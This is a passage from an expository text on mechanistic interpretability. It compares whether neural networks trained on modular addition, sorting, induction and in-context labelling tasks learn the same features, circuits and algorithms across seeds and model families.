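| The same direction | How strongly the readout uses it |
| The same direction after rotation | The coordinates, so an SAE from one network can fail on the other until someone applies the rotation |
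| The same subspace | Which directions within it count as features |
| The same decodable information | The geometry of the representation, and whether either network uses the information |

The linear identifiability theorem guarantees something between the second and fourth of these, because the linear map between the two networks can stretch the representation as well as rotate it.

Decoding the same information from two networks is very weak evidence that they share features, unless researchers limit the decoder. A layer that is an invertible function of the pixels contains all the information in the photograph, so a sufficiently powerful probe could find the same features in almost any pair of image classifiers. A linear probe is a stricter test, but it can still find quantities that the network barely uses, as it did in the bracket networks.

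The difference between a shared direction and a shared subspace matters most for the idea that networks have the same features but use them differently. Suppose a network's activations fill the plane from the earlier example and its readout is (1, 0). In dictionary P, p₁ has the largest effect, raising the output by 1, while p₂ and p₃ each lower it by 0.5. In dictionary Q, q₁ has the largest effect, lowering the output by 1, while q₂ and q₃ each raise it by 0.5. Both dictionaries accurately describe the same network. If two networks share only the plane, researchers can compare how much each relies on the plane as a whole, but a difference in how they use individual features might come entirely from the choice of dictionary.

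## Does modular addition have one learned algorithm or several?

Researchers comparing two language models don't know in advance which features to expect, so flaws in the SAEs may cause a poor match. Modular addition largely avoids this problem. The task is to add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number n, much as 10 o'clock plus 3 hours makes 1 o'clock. Small networks can learn it perfectly, and their features are simple enough to write down. Even so, researchers disagree about whether these networks learn one algorithm or several.

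### Numbers on a circle

For addition modulo n = 59, the network receives two numbers a and b, each from 0 to 58, and scores every possible answer c. The correct answer for 5 and 7 is 12. It is also 12 for 21 and 50, because 21 + 50 = 71 and 71 − 59 = 12.

Trained networks often represent each number by a cosine and a sine:

a → (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/59

These are called Fourier features, and the whole number k is their frequency. They place the 59 numbers around a circle. At frequency 1, consecutive numbers are 6.1° apart, so 5 is at 30.5° and 7 is at 42.7°. The answer, 12, is at 73.2°, which is the sum of the two angles. At frequency 17, consecutive numbers are 103.7° apart, but the angles still add the same way. A network usually has several frequencies, each with its own circle.

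There are two main accounts of how networks combine these features. In the Clock account, the network multiplies them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 5 and 7 at frequency 1, the result is the point (0.29, 0.96), at 73.2°. The network then scores each possible answer c by taking the dot product of this point with the point for c. The score is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c = 12.

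In the Pizza account, the network adds the two vectors instead. Half the sum of the vectors for 5 and 7 is (0.80, 0.59), at 36.6°. This is half the angle of the answer, so the network has to double it. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Neurons that replace negative values with zero can compute an absolute value more easily than they can multiply two inputs. The account is called Pizza because the averages for each answer lie along a line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc into slices.

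The average of two points on a circle is shorter the further apart they are. The Pizza score therefore has an extra factor that depends on a − b:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For 5 and 7 the factor hardly matters. But 21 and 50 are almost opposite each other at frequency 1, so their average is close to the centre:

| Inputs | Clock: combined point | Clock: score for 12 | Pizza: average | Pizza: score for 12 |
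|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 7 | (0.29, 0.96) | 1 | (0.80, 0.59) | 0.99 |
| 21 and 50 | (0.29, 0.96) | 1 | (−0.02, −0.02) | 0.03 |

Using several frequencies helps both methods. At frequency 1 alone, the Clock gives the wrong answers 11 and 13 a score of 0.994, barely below the correct answer's score of 1. If the network adds the scores from frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the correct answer gets 3 and the best wrong answer gets 1.94. Extra frequencies also help the Pizza with distant inputs. At frequency 17, 21 and 50 are no longer nearly opposite, and the extra factor is 0.44 instead of 0.03.

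### One family, many choices of frequency

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) described the Clock algorithm under the name "Fourier multiplication". They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible pairs for n = 113. The transformer quickly memorized those pairs but learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

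The trained transformer relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95% of the variance in its scores. Removing any of these frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

This is strong evidence about which quantities the network's output depends on, but weaker evidence about how the network computes them, because the Pizza score also contains cos(w(a + b − c)). Nanda and colleagues also found that products of the two inputs' features described most neurons well. However, such products can appear when a neuron adds two waves and replaces negative values with zero, so they do not show that the network multiplied the inputs beforehand.

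Chughtai and colleagues treated the algorithm as one case of a more general method. In their account, the network represents each number as a rotation matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and reads out the answer by checking which answer's rotation would undo the result. For modular addition, each frequency gives a different set of rotations. The method also works for reordering objects, with other matrices in place of rotations.

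They found evidence of this method in plain layered networks and transformers on seven such tasks, with four seeds for each. The seed affected both how many sets of matrices a network used and which ones. Transformers consistently used fewer sets than the plain networks, despite having more parameters.

For modular addition with a prime n, the choice of frequency can be arbitrary. If n = 59 and we rename every number a as 17a mod 59, addition still works, because 17a + 17b = 17(a + b), but the circle for frequency 17 becomes the circle for frequency 1. So neither frequency is better on its own, and the random initial weights can decide between them. Some combinations of frequencies may still be better than others.

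Symmetry can't fully explain the variation, though. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks to combine reorderings of five objects, a task where the possible sets of matrices were not interchangeable. The networks still differed, although two sets were the most common and one never appeared.

The choice of frequency strongly affects measures of similarity. If two networks have no frequencies in common, their input features are completely uncorrelated across the 59 numbers, so linear predictivity and CKA between these features are both zero, even if the networks process them in the same way. Yet both networks can give the correct answer a probability of almost 1, so the KL divergence between their outputs is nearly zero. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of networks with nearly equal outputs and dissimilar representations, and modular addition suggests that ordinary training can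 produce such pairs too.

### Evidence for two algorithms

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks differ in more than their frequencies. They compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59, one with standard attention, which learns how much weight to give each input, and one with constant attention, which always weights the inputs equally. They concluded that the standard network used the Clock algorithm and the constant-attention network used the Pizza algorithm.

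To distinguish the algorithms automatically, they defined two measures:

- Gradient symmetricity: the average cosine similarity between the effects of small changes to a's vector and to b's vector on an output score. It should be close to 1 for the Pizza, because the network uses only the sum of the two vectors. It is generally lower for the Clock.
- Distance irrelevance: how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b, divided by how much it varies overall. It is low if the score depends mainly on a − b, as in the Pizza.

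The constant-attention network had a gradient symmetricity of 0.99 and a distance irrelevance of 0.17. For the standard network, the values were 0.33 and 0.85.

The researchers also altered the networks' input vectors to keep only some of the circles. With one circle, the constant-attention network was 32.8% accurate and failed completely for certain values of a − b, as the Pizza account predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the standard network. The constant-attention network also reached 100% after the researchers added three more circles, which helped with the pairs that the first three handled badly.

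Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention between the two extremes. The networks tended to resemble the Clock when they had more learned attention and the Pizza when they had less. In wider networks, the change from Pizza to Clock happened at a higher level of learned attention. Some networks may use different algorithms on different circles.

These results appeared to be a good example of networks that share features but combine them differently, although the two algorithms did not cover all the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy had input vectors that formed clear circles by the researchers' strict standard. In others, the vectors formed lines or more complicated curves. Some of these networks may still have used Fourier features, since plotting a mixture of two frequencies can produce such curves.

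### A common template

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm. The algorithm is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which allows some modular sums to be split into smaller ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, so a sum modulo 91 can be found from the same sum modulo 7 and modulo 13. If those results are 3 and 10, the answer must be 10.

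The theorem can't split addition modulo 59, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with approximate groups of numbers. A neuron tuned to 12 at frequency 17 responds most strongly to 12, and almost as strongly to 5 and 19, because steps of 7 are adjacent on that circle. Other frequencies put different numbers next to 12:

| Frequency | Nearest neighbours of 12 on the circle |
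|---|---|
| 3 | 32 and 51 |
| 17 | 5 and 19 |
| 44 | 8 and 16 |

Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of likely numbers, and only 12 ranks highly in all three groups. The researchers proved that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed for one answer to stand out clearly grows only logarithmically with n. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically with n.

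They tested the account by replacing neurons with simple waves fitted to their activity. The replacement did not reduce accuracy in many networks with different designs, depths and training settings. Separate waves in a and b were enough for plain layered networks, but transformers also needed waves in a + b after the first layer.

The number of frequencies depended on the network's design as well as on n. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable input vectors used every distinct frequency, which would be 29 for n = 59. Adding trainable input vectors or another layer reduced this to a handful, and the researchers don't know why.

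The evidence supports a broad common template in which the network selects several frequencies and its neurons respond to groups of numbers containing the answer. The template doesn't specify how the network combines the two inputs. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a set of connected points, which programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, Zhong and colleagues found a real difference in how networks implement the template.

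### A disc or a torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the common template, went further. In December 2025 they argued that the Clock and Pizza networks implement the same algorithm with equivalent representations. Their analysis starts with what they call a simple neuron. Before it replaces negative values with zero, such a neuron computes

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φL) + cos(wb + φR)

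The phases φL and φR determine which values of a and b the neuron responds to most strongly. The researchers grouped the neurons in the first hidden layer by frequency and asked what shape their combined activity forms across all pairs of inputs.

They proved that, under certain conditions on how the phases vary, there are only two possibilities. The proof expands each cosine using cos(x + φ) = cos x cos φ − sin x sin φ. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the expansion becomes

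N(a, b) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The phase φ is fixed for each neuron, so only the two sums in brackets vary with the input. All the neurons' values therefore depend on two coordinates, which are those of the vector sum in the Pizza account, and the points fill a disc.

If the phases are independent, the two inputs can't be grouped in this way. The activity then has four coordinates: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These give a position on one circle for a and on another for b, and together the two circles form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together maps the torus onto the disc.

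Neither case produces the Clock's circle, where a point's position depends only on a + b. Simple neurons add a wave in a to a wave in b, but forming that circle requires multiplying the waves.

To see which shape networks learn, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most. They applied it to one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and to two networks without attention. One of these added the input vectors, and the other concatenated them, or placed them side by side:

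| Network | How it receives the inputs | Variance explained | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | Constant attention | Over 99% by two components | Disc |
| Clock | Learned attention | Over 99% by two components | Disc |
| Added inputs | Sum of the two vectors | Over 99% by two components | Disc |
| Concatenated inputs | Both vectors side by side | About 25% by each of four components | Torus |

The two components alone don't rule out the Clock, because the Clock's circle is also two-dimensional. But the points fill a disc, and those for which a and b are far apart lie near the centre. The supposed Clock network therefore had the dependence on a − b that Zhong and colleagues had associated with the Pizza.

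The researchers also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which input pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. In both kinds of attention network, a and b tended to be close in these pairs, which indicates nearly equal phases. In networks with concatenated inputs, the pairs were much more spread out.

In deeper networks, they identified the shape of each layer's activity by counting its holes. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops around an enclosed space. With either kind of attention, the first layer usually formed a disc and later layers formed a disc or a circle. With concatenated inputs, the activity went directly from a torus to a circle. The method has trouble detecting small holes, so some of the discs in later layers may have been circles.

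### Do the disc and the torus count as the same algorithm?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say they do, because both are steps in the same overall map from a torus of input pairs to a circle of answers. There is a good mathematical case for this. Suppose a layer has many simple neurons with evenly spread phases, and each neuron's readout weight for answer c is cos(wc + φL + φR). Adding up the neurons' outputs then gives a score proportional to one of these formulas:

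- If the phases are equal: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)), the Pizza score.
- If the phases are independent: cos(w(a + b − c)), the Clock score.

The same type of neuron and the same readout rule can therefore produce either score. A network can produce the Clock's scores without multiplying the inputs first. This fits the researchers' finding that networks with concatenated inputs score at the Clock end of both measures from Zhong and colleagues.

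The sum over phases also shows how a network can double an angle. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling by checking the layer's output for every possible input, but they had not explained how its neurons produced it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) set out to explain this by treating the layer as performing numerical integration, which approximates an integral by adding up many values.

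But if an algorithm is a sequence of intermediate quantities, the disc and the torus are different algorithms. The torus keeps a and b separate, so a researcher could replace b's features in the hidden layer without changing a's. That isn't possible in the disc, which keeps only the sum of a and b. The networks also fail differently. With only frequency 1, a disc network would have almost no signal for the pair 21 and 50, while a torus network would handle it as well as any other pair. The networks therefore seem best described as belonging to one family of algorithms but using different intermediate steps.

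The two attention networks are harder to tell apart. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that gradient symmetricity still differed strongly between them, although neither of the older measures could classify every network. With learned attention, which they describe as a weak source of nonlinearity in this setting, some first-layer neurons also contained a wave in a + b, as the Clock account would predict. Their claim that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice" is therefore too strong if it is meant to exclude partial Clocks.

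Zhong and colleagues could defend their distinction by pointing to their definition of the Pizza, which is based on how its scores depend on a − b, not on the exact circuit that computes them. By that definition, networks that share a disc in the first layer could still use different algorithms, because their final scores can depend on a − b to different degrees. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives the original account, describing the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities and citing Nanda and colleagues.

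### The verdict depends on the level of detail

Much of the dispute is about how finely to describe an algorithm:

| Level of detail | Do the trained networks match? |
|---|---|
| Family: Fourier features, combined to favour a + b | Mostly, although the networks without clear circles remain uncertain |
| Frequencies | No, they vary with the seed |
| Geometry of the first hidden layer | Largely the same for both kinds of attention, but different for concatenated inputs |
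| Weights | No, since different frequencies require different weights |

These results fit weak universality better than strong universality. They also weaken what had seemed a clear case of networks sharing features but combining them differently. Networks trained from different seeds learn different frequencies, so they often don't share specific features, and the two kinds of attention network seem to combine their features more similarly than Zhong and colleagues thought. Networks with concatenated inputs may be a better example of combining features differently, but they differ in design as well as in training run.

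It is uncertain how much of this carries over to larger models. With n = 59 there are only 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, so researchers can check every one. They also know the correct answer and can describe the useful features with a formula. Language models perform many tasks at once, and Nanda and colleagues caution that larger models solve much harder problems using more and larger circuits.

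The symmetry of modular addition may also exaggerate how arbitrary features are. When n is prime, no single frequency is more useful than another, whereas a feature for fur is more useful than most alternatives for recognizing dogs. Networks trained on photographs may therefore be more likely to learn the same features. But the task may understate how much networks differ in their answers. Networks that have learned it perfectly give the same answer to every input, so they show no predictive multiplicity. Their different methods lead to different answers only when the networks are damaged, for instance by removing circles.

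## Do transformers trained on the same task settle on the same algorithm?

Unlike modular addition, most tasks have inputs that even a well-trained network can get wrong, and networks that use different algorithms may give different answers on those inputs. Sorting is a convenient example because researchers can train a network on short lists and test it on long ones.

### Two ways to sort a list

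In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to sort randomly ordered lists of 16 different whole numbers. The network writes the numbers one at a time, from smallest to largest, so at each step it has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote. One attention layer is enough for this, but the researchers gave each network two, with one attention head in each layer.

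The trained networks all sorted lists of 16 perfectly. To see how, the researchers removed the second attention layer and tested the networks again. In almost every network, accuracy either stayed at 100% or fell to about zero. Every network needed its first attention layer. The researchers call networks that need only the first layer "single-stage" and networks that need both layers "two-stage".

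On longer lists, the two-stage networks remained almost perfect and the single-stage networks failed. The likely reason is that the numbers in a longer list are closer together. If a list contains K different numbers between 1 and N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (N + 1)/(K + 1). For N = 256:

| Numbers in the list | Average gap |
|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 |
| 64 | 4.0 |
| 128 | 2.0 |
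| 256 | 1.0 |

A single-stage network spreads its attention over several candidates for the next number, and its later parts select one. In lists of the training length, an average of about 3.6 numbers each received more than 4% of the attention. In lists eight times as long, 8.7 did. The first attention layer of a two-stage network attended to fewer candidates, about 1.5 at the training length and 3.1 in the longer lists.

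Single-stage networks can fail even on short lists if the numbers are consecutive. In training, a list of 32 numbers between 1 and 256 has a probability of about 10⁻³⁹ of being consecutive, so a network can fail on such lists without any noticeable effect on its loss.

Two-stage networks divide the work between their layers according to the size of the gap. When the next number was only 1 higher, most of these networks still found it without the second attention layer. When the researchers forced the second layer to attend to a number of their choice, the network output that number almost every time, whatever the gap. Doing the same to the first layer, with the change reaching the output only by paths that skip the second layer, sometimes worked at small gaps but lost its effect as the gap grew.

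The first layer also seems to help the second by setting an upper limit on its search. When the researchers changed which number the first layer attended to, the second layer's attention also moved and usually stayed between the current number and the first layer's target. At ordinary gaps, the second layer attended most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

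This upper limit is an intermediate quantity, and single-stage networks have no second attention layer to use it, so the two groups don't just do the same calculation in different places. But the networks may use more than two algorithms. A minority of two-stage networks needed the second layer even at a gap of 1, which suggests they divide the work differently from the rest.

### What decides which solution a network learns

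Gatmiry and colleagues kept the order of the training data fixed and varied only the initial weights. With numbers up to 128 and the same initial scale in both layers, 26 of 100 seeds led to a two-stage network. Small changes in scale were enough to make the result almost certain:

| Initial scale, layer 1 | Initial scale, layer 2 | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
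| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |

The researchers suggest that a layer with larger initial weights has larger gradients and so develops first. If the first layer solves the task before the second develops, further training changes the second layer little. This explanation fits the finding that, in single-stage networks, the second layer almost never attended to the number that the network went on to output.

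The 26% figure depends on the task and the size of the network. Nearly all seeds led to single-stage networks when the numbers went up to 64, and most led to two-stage networks when they went up to 512. With numbers up to 256, all networks with 32-dimensional embeddings were two-stage, but none with 80-dimensional embeddings were. The second layer seems to become useful when the task is hard for a single layer of that size.

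Ordinary training reaches both solutions, and both have almost zero loss, so both belong to the Rashomon set. The sorting networks reached different solutions even though they started from small weights. This is a counterexample to the idea, suggested by Braun and colleagues' work on small linear networks, that training from small weights might always lead to much the same solution.

### When the simpler solution works better

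The two-stage solution isn't always better. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of network to find the smallest number in a list, and the single-stage networks did better on longer lists. The two-stage networks tended to fail when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is more common in longer lists. They did better than the single-stage networks on some lists with repeated numbers.

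A third task was to make change by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits. Networks that relied more on the second layer again tended to do better on larger sets of coins, but the networks varied along a continuous range instead of falling into two clear groups.

The failure on long lists also depends on having a single head per layer. When the researchers gave each layer two heads, all the networks could sort long lists, including those that didn't need the second layer. Language models typically have many heads per layer, so this failure may not occur in them, but they could still differ in how many stages they use. With four layers of one head each and equal initial scales, the sorting networks needed two, three or four of their attention layers, depending on the seed.

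Gatmiry and colleagues note that, in areas such as counting, addition and state tracking, other researchers have found several solutions to the same task that behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. State tracking means keeping a record of a situation as it changes step by step. The 2025 work on state tracking is further evidence that this is not limited to sorting.

### One induction circuit in three places

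Changing the random seed can also change a network's circuit without changing its algorithm. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studies induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If "a b" has appeared before and the current token is "a", the network should predict "b". A transformer can do this with two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head records the preceding token at each position. The later head attends to a position whose recorded token matches the current one and copies the token at that position.

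With three layers of one head each, the two heads can be in three different pairs of layers:

| Circuit | Records the previous token | Finds the match |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
| 1–3 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 |
| 2–3 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |

Musat and colleagues varied the initial strength of two matching steps, one from circuit 1–2 and one from circuit 2–3, and recorded which circuit won. Circuit 2–3 generally won when its own matching step started out stronger, but circuit 1–2 needed both steps to start out strong. The researchers suggest that an early lead for circuit 2–3 holds back circuit 1–3, which leaves room for circuit 1–2.

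The winning circuit changed abruptly between circuit 2–3 and either of the others, because circuit 2–3 needs layer 2 or layer 3 to do a different job. The change was more gradual between circuits 1–2 and 1–3, which share the step in layer 1 and can develop together.

All three circuits perform the same two steps in the same order, so in Trott's terms they differ only in position. A layer-by-layer comparison of the networks would find different circuits, but these circuits follow the same algorithm by the definition used here.

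Musat and colleagues also describe a competition between two solutions that do differ as algorithms. A network can learn the induction circuit, or it can memorize which token usually follows which. Memorizing is easier, and once a network has done it, the examples it can already answer no longer help the induction circuit to form. Let r be the share of rare tokens, whose partners the network can't memorize, and v the share of common tokens that appear with an unusual partner. In a simplified transformer with only attention layers, the researchers proved that memorization multiplies the average gradient for the induction circuit by about

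r + (1 − r)v

If 10% of tokens are rare and 20% of common tokens have an unusual partner, the induction circuit receives only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 of the training signal it would otherwise get, so it forms later. Differences in training data or training time, as well as in seeds, can therefore lead two networks to rely on different algorithms.

### Extracting programs from ten seeds

If layer positions and other details of a circuit can vary while the algorithm stays the same, it makes sense to compare networks in a form that leaves these details out. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, do this by turning small transformers into readable programs. RASP is a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer, such as selecting earlier positions and combining the information found there. The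 method has four steps:

1. Translate the whole transformer into a program, with a variable for each path that information can take. This is exact only if a linear operation can stand in for the network's normalization steps.
2. Remove the parts of the program that have little effect on its answers.
3. Where possible, replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "select the positions that hold the same token".
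4. Keep the shortest program that gives the same answers as the transformer on at least 90% of inputs.

One task was to find the most frequent symbol in a string. The method first translated a one-layer transformer into a program of 56 lines and a four-layer transformer into one of 16,201,616 lines, but both programs shrank to equivalent three-line versions. Both versions attend equally to every position to get each symbol's share of the string, and use these shares as the scores.

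Huang and colleagues then trained ten networks from different seeds on each of eight tasks. On the task of finding the most frequent symbol, the method produced seven different computation graphs, which show the parts that remain after pruning and how they connect. All seven corresponded to the same program. When there were only two symbols, six graphs corresponded to one program. Translating the graphs into programs reduced the variety in four of the eight tasks but not in the other four.

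This is good evidence that networks with different circuits can follow the same algorithm, but the method may exaggerate how often they do. It favours short programs made of standard parts, so it could hide small differences. It also worked mainly on networks that could handle inputs longer than those in training, and on the algorithmic tasks it failed on every network that could not. The seed affected whether a network could handle longer inputs, so the networks most likely to have an unusual algorithm are also the most likely to be left out of the comparison.

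The method sometimes found more than one algorithm. The researchers extracted two different programs from transformers trained to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats. One records groups of three symbols, and the other uses only selection and combination.

Their sorting program helps explain the results of Gatmiry and colleagues. It attends to numbers larger than the current one, especially the smallest of them, and then keeps only the leading candidate. This closely resembles the single-stage solution. Yet one single-layer, single-head network that Huang and colleagues trained on lists of up to 50 numbers correctly sorted lists of 101 to 150.

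The difference may come from the training data. Huang and colleagues used numbers up to 150, so in a list of 50 the average gap was about 3. In the sorting study, lists of 16 numbers up to 128 had an average gap of 7.6. Gatmiry and colleagues found that single-stage networks trained on lists of 64 numbers up to 256, where the average gap is 4, sorted consecutive numbers perfectly. A single-stage network may therefore sort long lists well if its training includes enough small gaps.

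### Three-dimensional cores

Another way to ignore irrelevant details is to look for the smallest part of the activations that a task needs. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) calls this part an algorithmic core. To find it, Schiffman looks for directions along which the activations vary a lot and which strongly affect the output. A core is sufficient if the network still performs well when only the core remains, and necessary if removing it reduces performance to about chance.

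Schiffman first trained three single-layer transformers, each with a different seed, on a four-state Markov chain, where the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The networks reached nearly the best possible accuracy with very different weights. In each network's 64-dimensional hidden state, he found a three-dimensional core that was both necessary and sufficient.

The three cores were nearly perpendicular subspaces, at angles of 75° to 90°. But their contents matched closely, with average canonical correlations near 0.99, so a linear map could almost turn one core into another. Schiffman also fitted a linear map that predicts the core's next value from its current one. Its eigenvalues, which don't depend on the choice of coordinates, closely matched those of the true Markov chain.

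This match is less surprising than it looks, because the best prediction depends only on the current state, so an ideal core needs just four points, one for each state. If four such points don't lie in a single plane, they span three dimensions, and a linear map can turn any such set into any other once both sets are centred. Two cores that record only the current state must therefore have canonical correlations of 1. They must also give the right eigenvalues, because the Markov chain determines how the state changes, however the network encodes it. The experiment shows that the networks keep the state in a small, separable part of their activations, but it can't show that they share an algorithm in any stronger sense.

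Schiffman trained three transformers on addition modulo 53. All three developed cores that rotate numbers around circles, but with different frequencies, as other researchers had found. When he continued training with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. Without weight decay, the cores stayed small.

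Weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, which favours using all the frequencies rather than a few. Suppose the correct answer needs a total lead of 1 over the others, and every frequency contributes equally. A network with one frequency needs a strength of 1, which has a square of 1. With 26 frequencies, each needs a strength of only 1/26, and the squares add up to 1/26, or about 0.04. If every network eventually used all the frequencies, different seeds would no longer lead to different choices of frequency. Some of the variation between seeds may therefore reflect when training stops.

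Schiffman also studied six language models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. In each, a single direction controlled whether the model chose a singular or plural verb, and reversing it made the model choose the wrong one. Encoding a choice between two options takes at least one direction, so finding only one isn't very informative. But because reversing it changed the verb, we know the models use the information rather than just containing it.

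He found a two-step process in another task, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Each model had one core at each of two sites, and the linear map linking the two cores transferred between model families. This is closer to evidence of a shared algorithm because it concerns how one intermediate quantity leads to the next.

### The same lookup with different settings

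The most detailed comparison of language models is in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026). Gao and Gao tested Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which come from three different developers. They gave each model a list of sentences with invented labels, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments, and then asked it to label a new sentence. The model could not have memorized what these labels meant, so it had to work out the pattern from the prompt.

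Gao and Gao describe the mechanism as a lookup table inside the prompt:

1. In the middle layers, a group of attention heads copies the class of each example sentence, such as "complaint", to the position of the label that follows it.
2. The model works out the class of the new sentence.
3. In later layers, "reader" heads compare this class with the classes stored at the labels, and copy the labels that match.
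4. "Brake" heads work against the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

They tested the first and third steps by changing the prompt. Each token has keys, which attract attention, and values, which hold the information that a head copies. When the researchers swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, the change affected the answer mainly through the values at the label positions. When they replaced an example sentence with one of the other class, the change affected the answer through the keys. Both results held in all three models.

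The models differ in how they carry out the lookup:

| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a changed sentence's effect that passes through 20 reader heads | About 60% | All | About half |
| Heads that work out the new sentence's class | Two carry 40% of the effect | Spread over more heads | Spread over more heads |
| Route from the readers to the output | About two-thirds through later layers | About two-thirds through later layers | Mostly direct |

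A signal that some label has appeared more than once also controls the lookup. A head's attention across all positions must add up to 1, so a reader with nothing to look up puts most of its attention on the first token of the prompt. The signal lowers the first token's score relative to the matching labels. Suppose that, before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the matching labels have a weight of 4, the other labels 2 and the first token 60. The matching labels then receive 4/66, or 6%, of the attention. In one Qwen head, the signal lowered the first token's relative score by 3.25. In this example, a change of that size would divide the first token's weight by about 26 and raise the matching labels' share of attention to 48%.

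This gate is much weaker in Llama. On prompts with four examples and no repeated label, Llama still answered with a label 67% of the time, while Qwen did so only 10% of the time. The two models can therefore share a mechanism but behave very differently on the same prompts because one step differs in strength, much as two networks can have the same features but different readouts.

How the models detect repetition is also less certain than the rest. Gao and Gao removed 16 heads that detect repeated labels. This shifted the signal as expected in all three models, but only Qwen's answers changed as their account predicts.

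They counted a step as shared if the same intervention had an effect in the same direction in each model, even if the effect was up to three times larger in one model than in another. They also point out that some steps follow from the design of transformers. For instance, any transformer that stores a class at a label's position has to read it through that position's keys, so finding this step in three models is weak evidence that training converges on the same algorithm.

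The brake heads are more informative, because nothing in the design requires them. Removing 24 of them from each model raised the correct label's log probability, relative to the other label's, by 1.39 in Qwen and 1.90 in Llama. Removing random sets of heads had much smaller effects. No single brake head in Llama had an effect above 0.12, so someone comparing the models head by head might have missed this similarity.

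### Many explanations of one network

Méloux and colleagues showed that even a tiny network that computes XOR can have more than one circuit, although comparisons of circuits assume that each network has only one. They tested which algorithms aligned with the network, and they also searched for every part of it that could compute XOR on its own and every way of reading the neurons in that part as logic gates. Many different circuits gave exactly the right answers, and the researchers found several valid interpretations of a single circuit.

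A small example shows how one network can contain two circuits. Suppose it has the hidden units (a, b, AND, OR), the readout (0.5, 0.5, −1.5, 0.5) and answers "yes" when the output is above 0.25. One circuit keeps only a, b and AND, and the other keeps only OR and AND:

| a | b | Whole network | a, b and AND | OR and AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
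| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

Both circuits give the same yes-or-no answers as the whole network. If one researcher found the first circuit and another found the second in an exact copy of the network, they might conclude that the two networks use different algorithms. Removing units one at a time wouldn't show whether they were right, because AND is the only essential unit. The network still answers correctly without OR, and also without a and b.

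Interpretations can also differ simply because of notation. A neuron that is active only when both inputs are 1 computes AND if high activity stands for 1, and NAND (the opposite of AND) if high activity stands for 0. Both readings are correct as long as the next gate is reinterpreted to match. If researchers read two networks using different conventions, this difference in notation would look like a difference between the networks.

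Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers might not always need a unique explanation, because one that predicts how a network responds to changes may be good enough for controlling it. That is reasonable for a single network, but a claim that two networks differ needs more support.

### What a fair comparison needs

As with sparse autoencoders, researchers need to measure how much explanations of a single network vary with the extraction method's seed or settings before comparing networks. If two circuits from the same network share 60% of their parts on average, and circuits from two different networks share 55%, only the difference of 5 percentage points could be due to the networks.

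Huang and colleagues found seven graphs for the most frequent symbol, but some of the variation may come from the pruning rather than from the networks. They note that changing how strongly the method favours short programs can change the program it extracts. Repeating the pruning on one of the ten networks would show how many of the seven graphs could arise from pruning alone.

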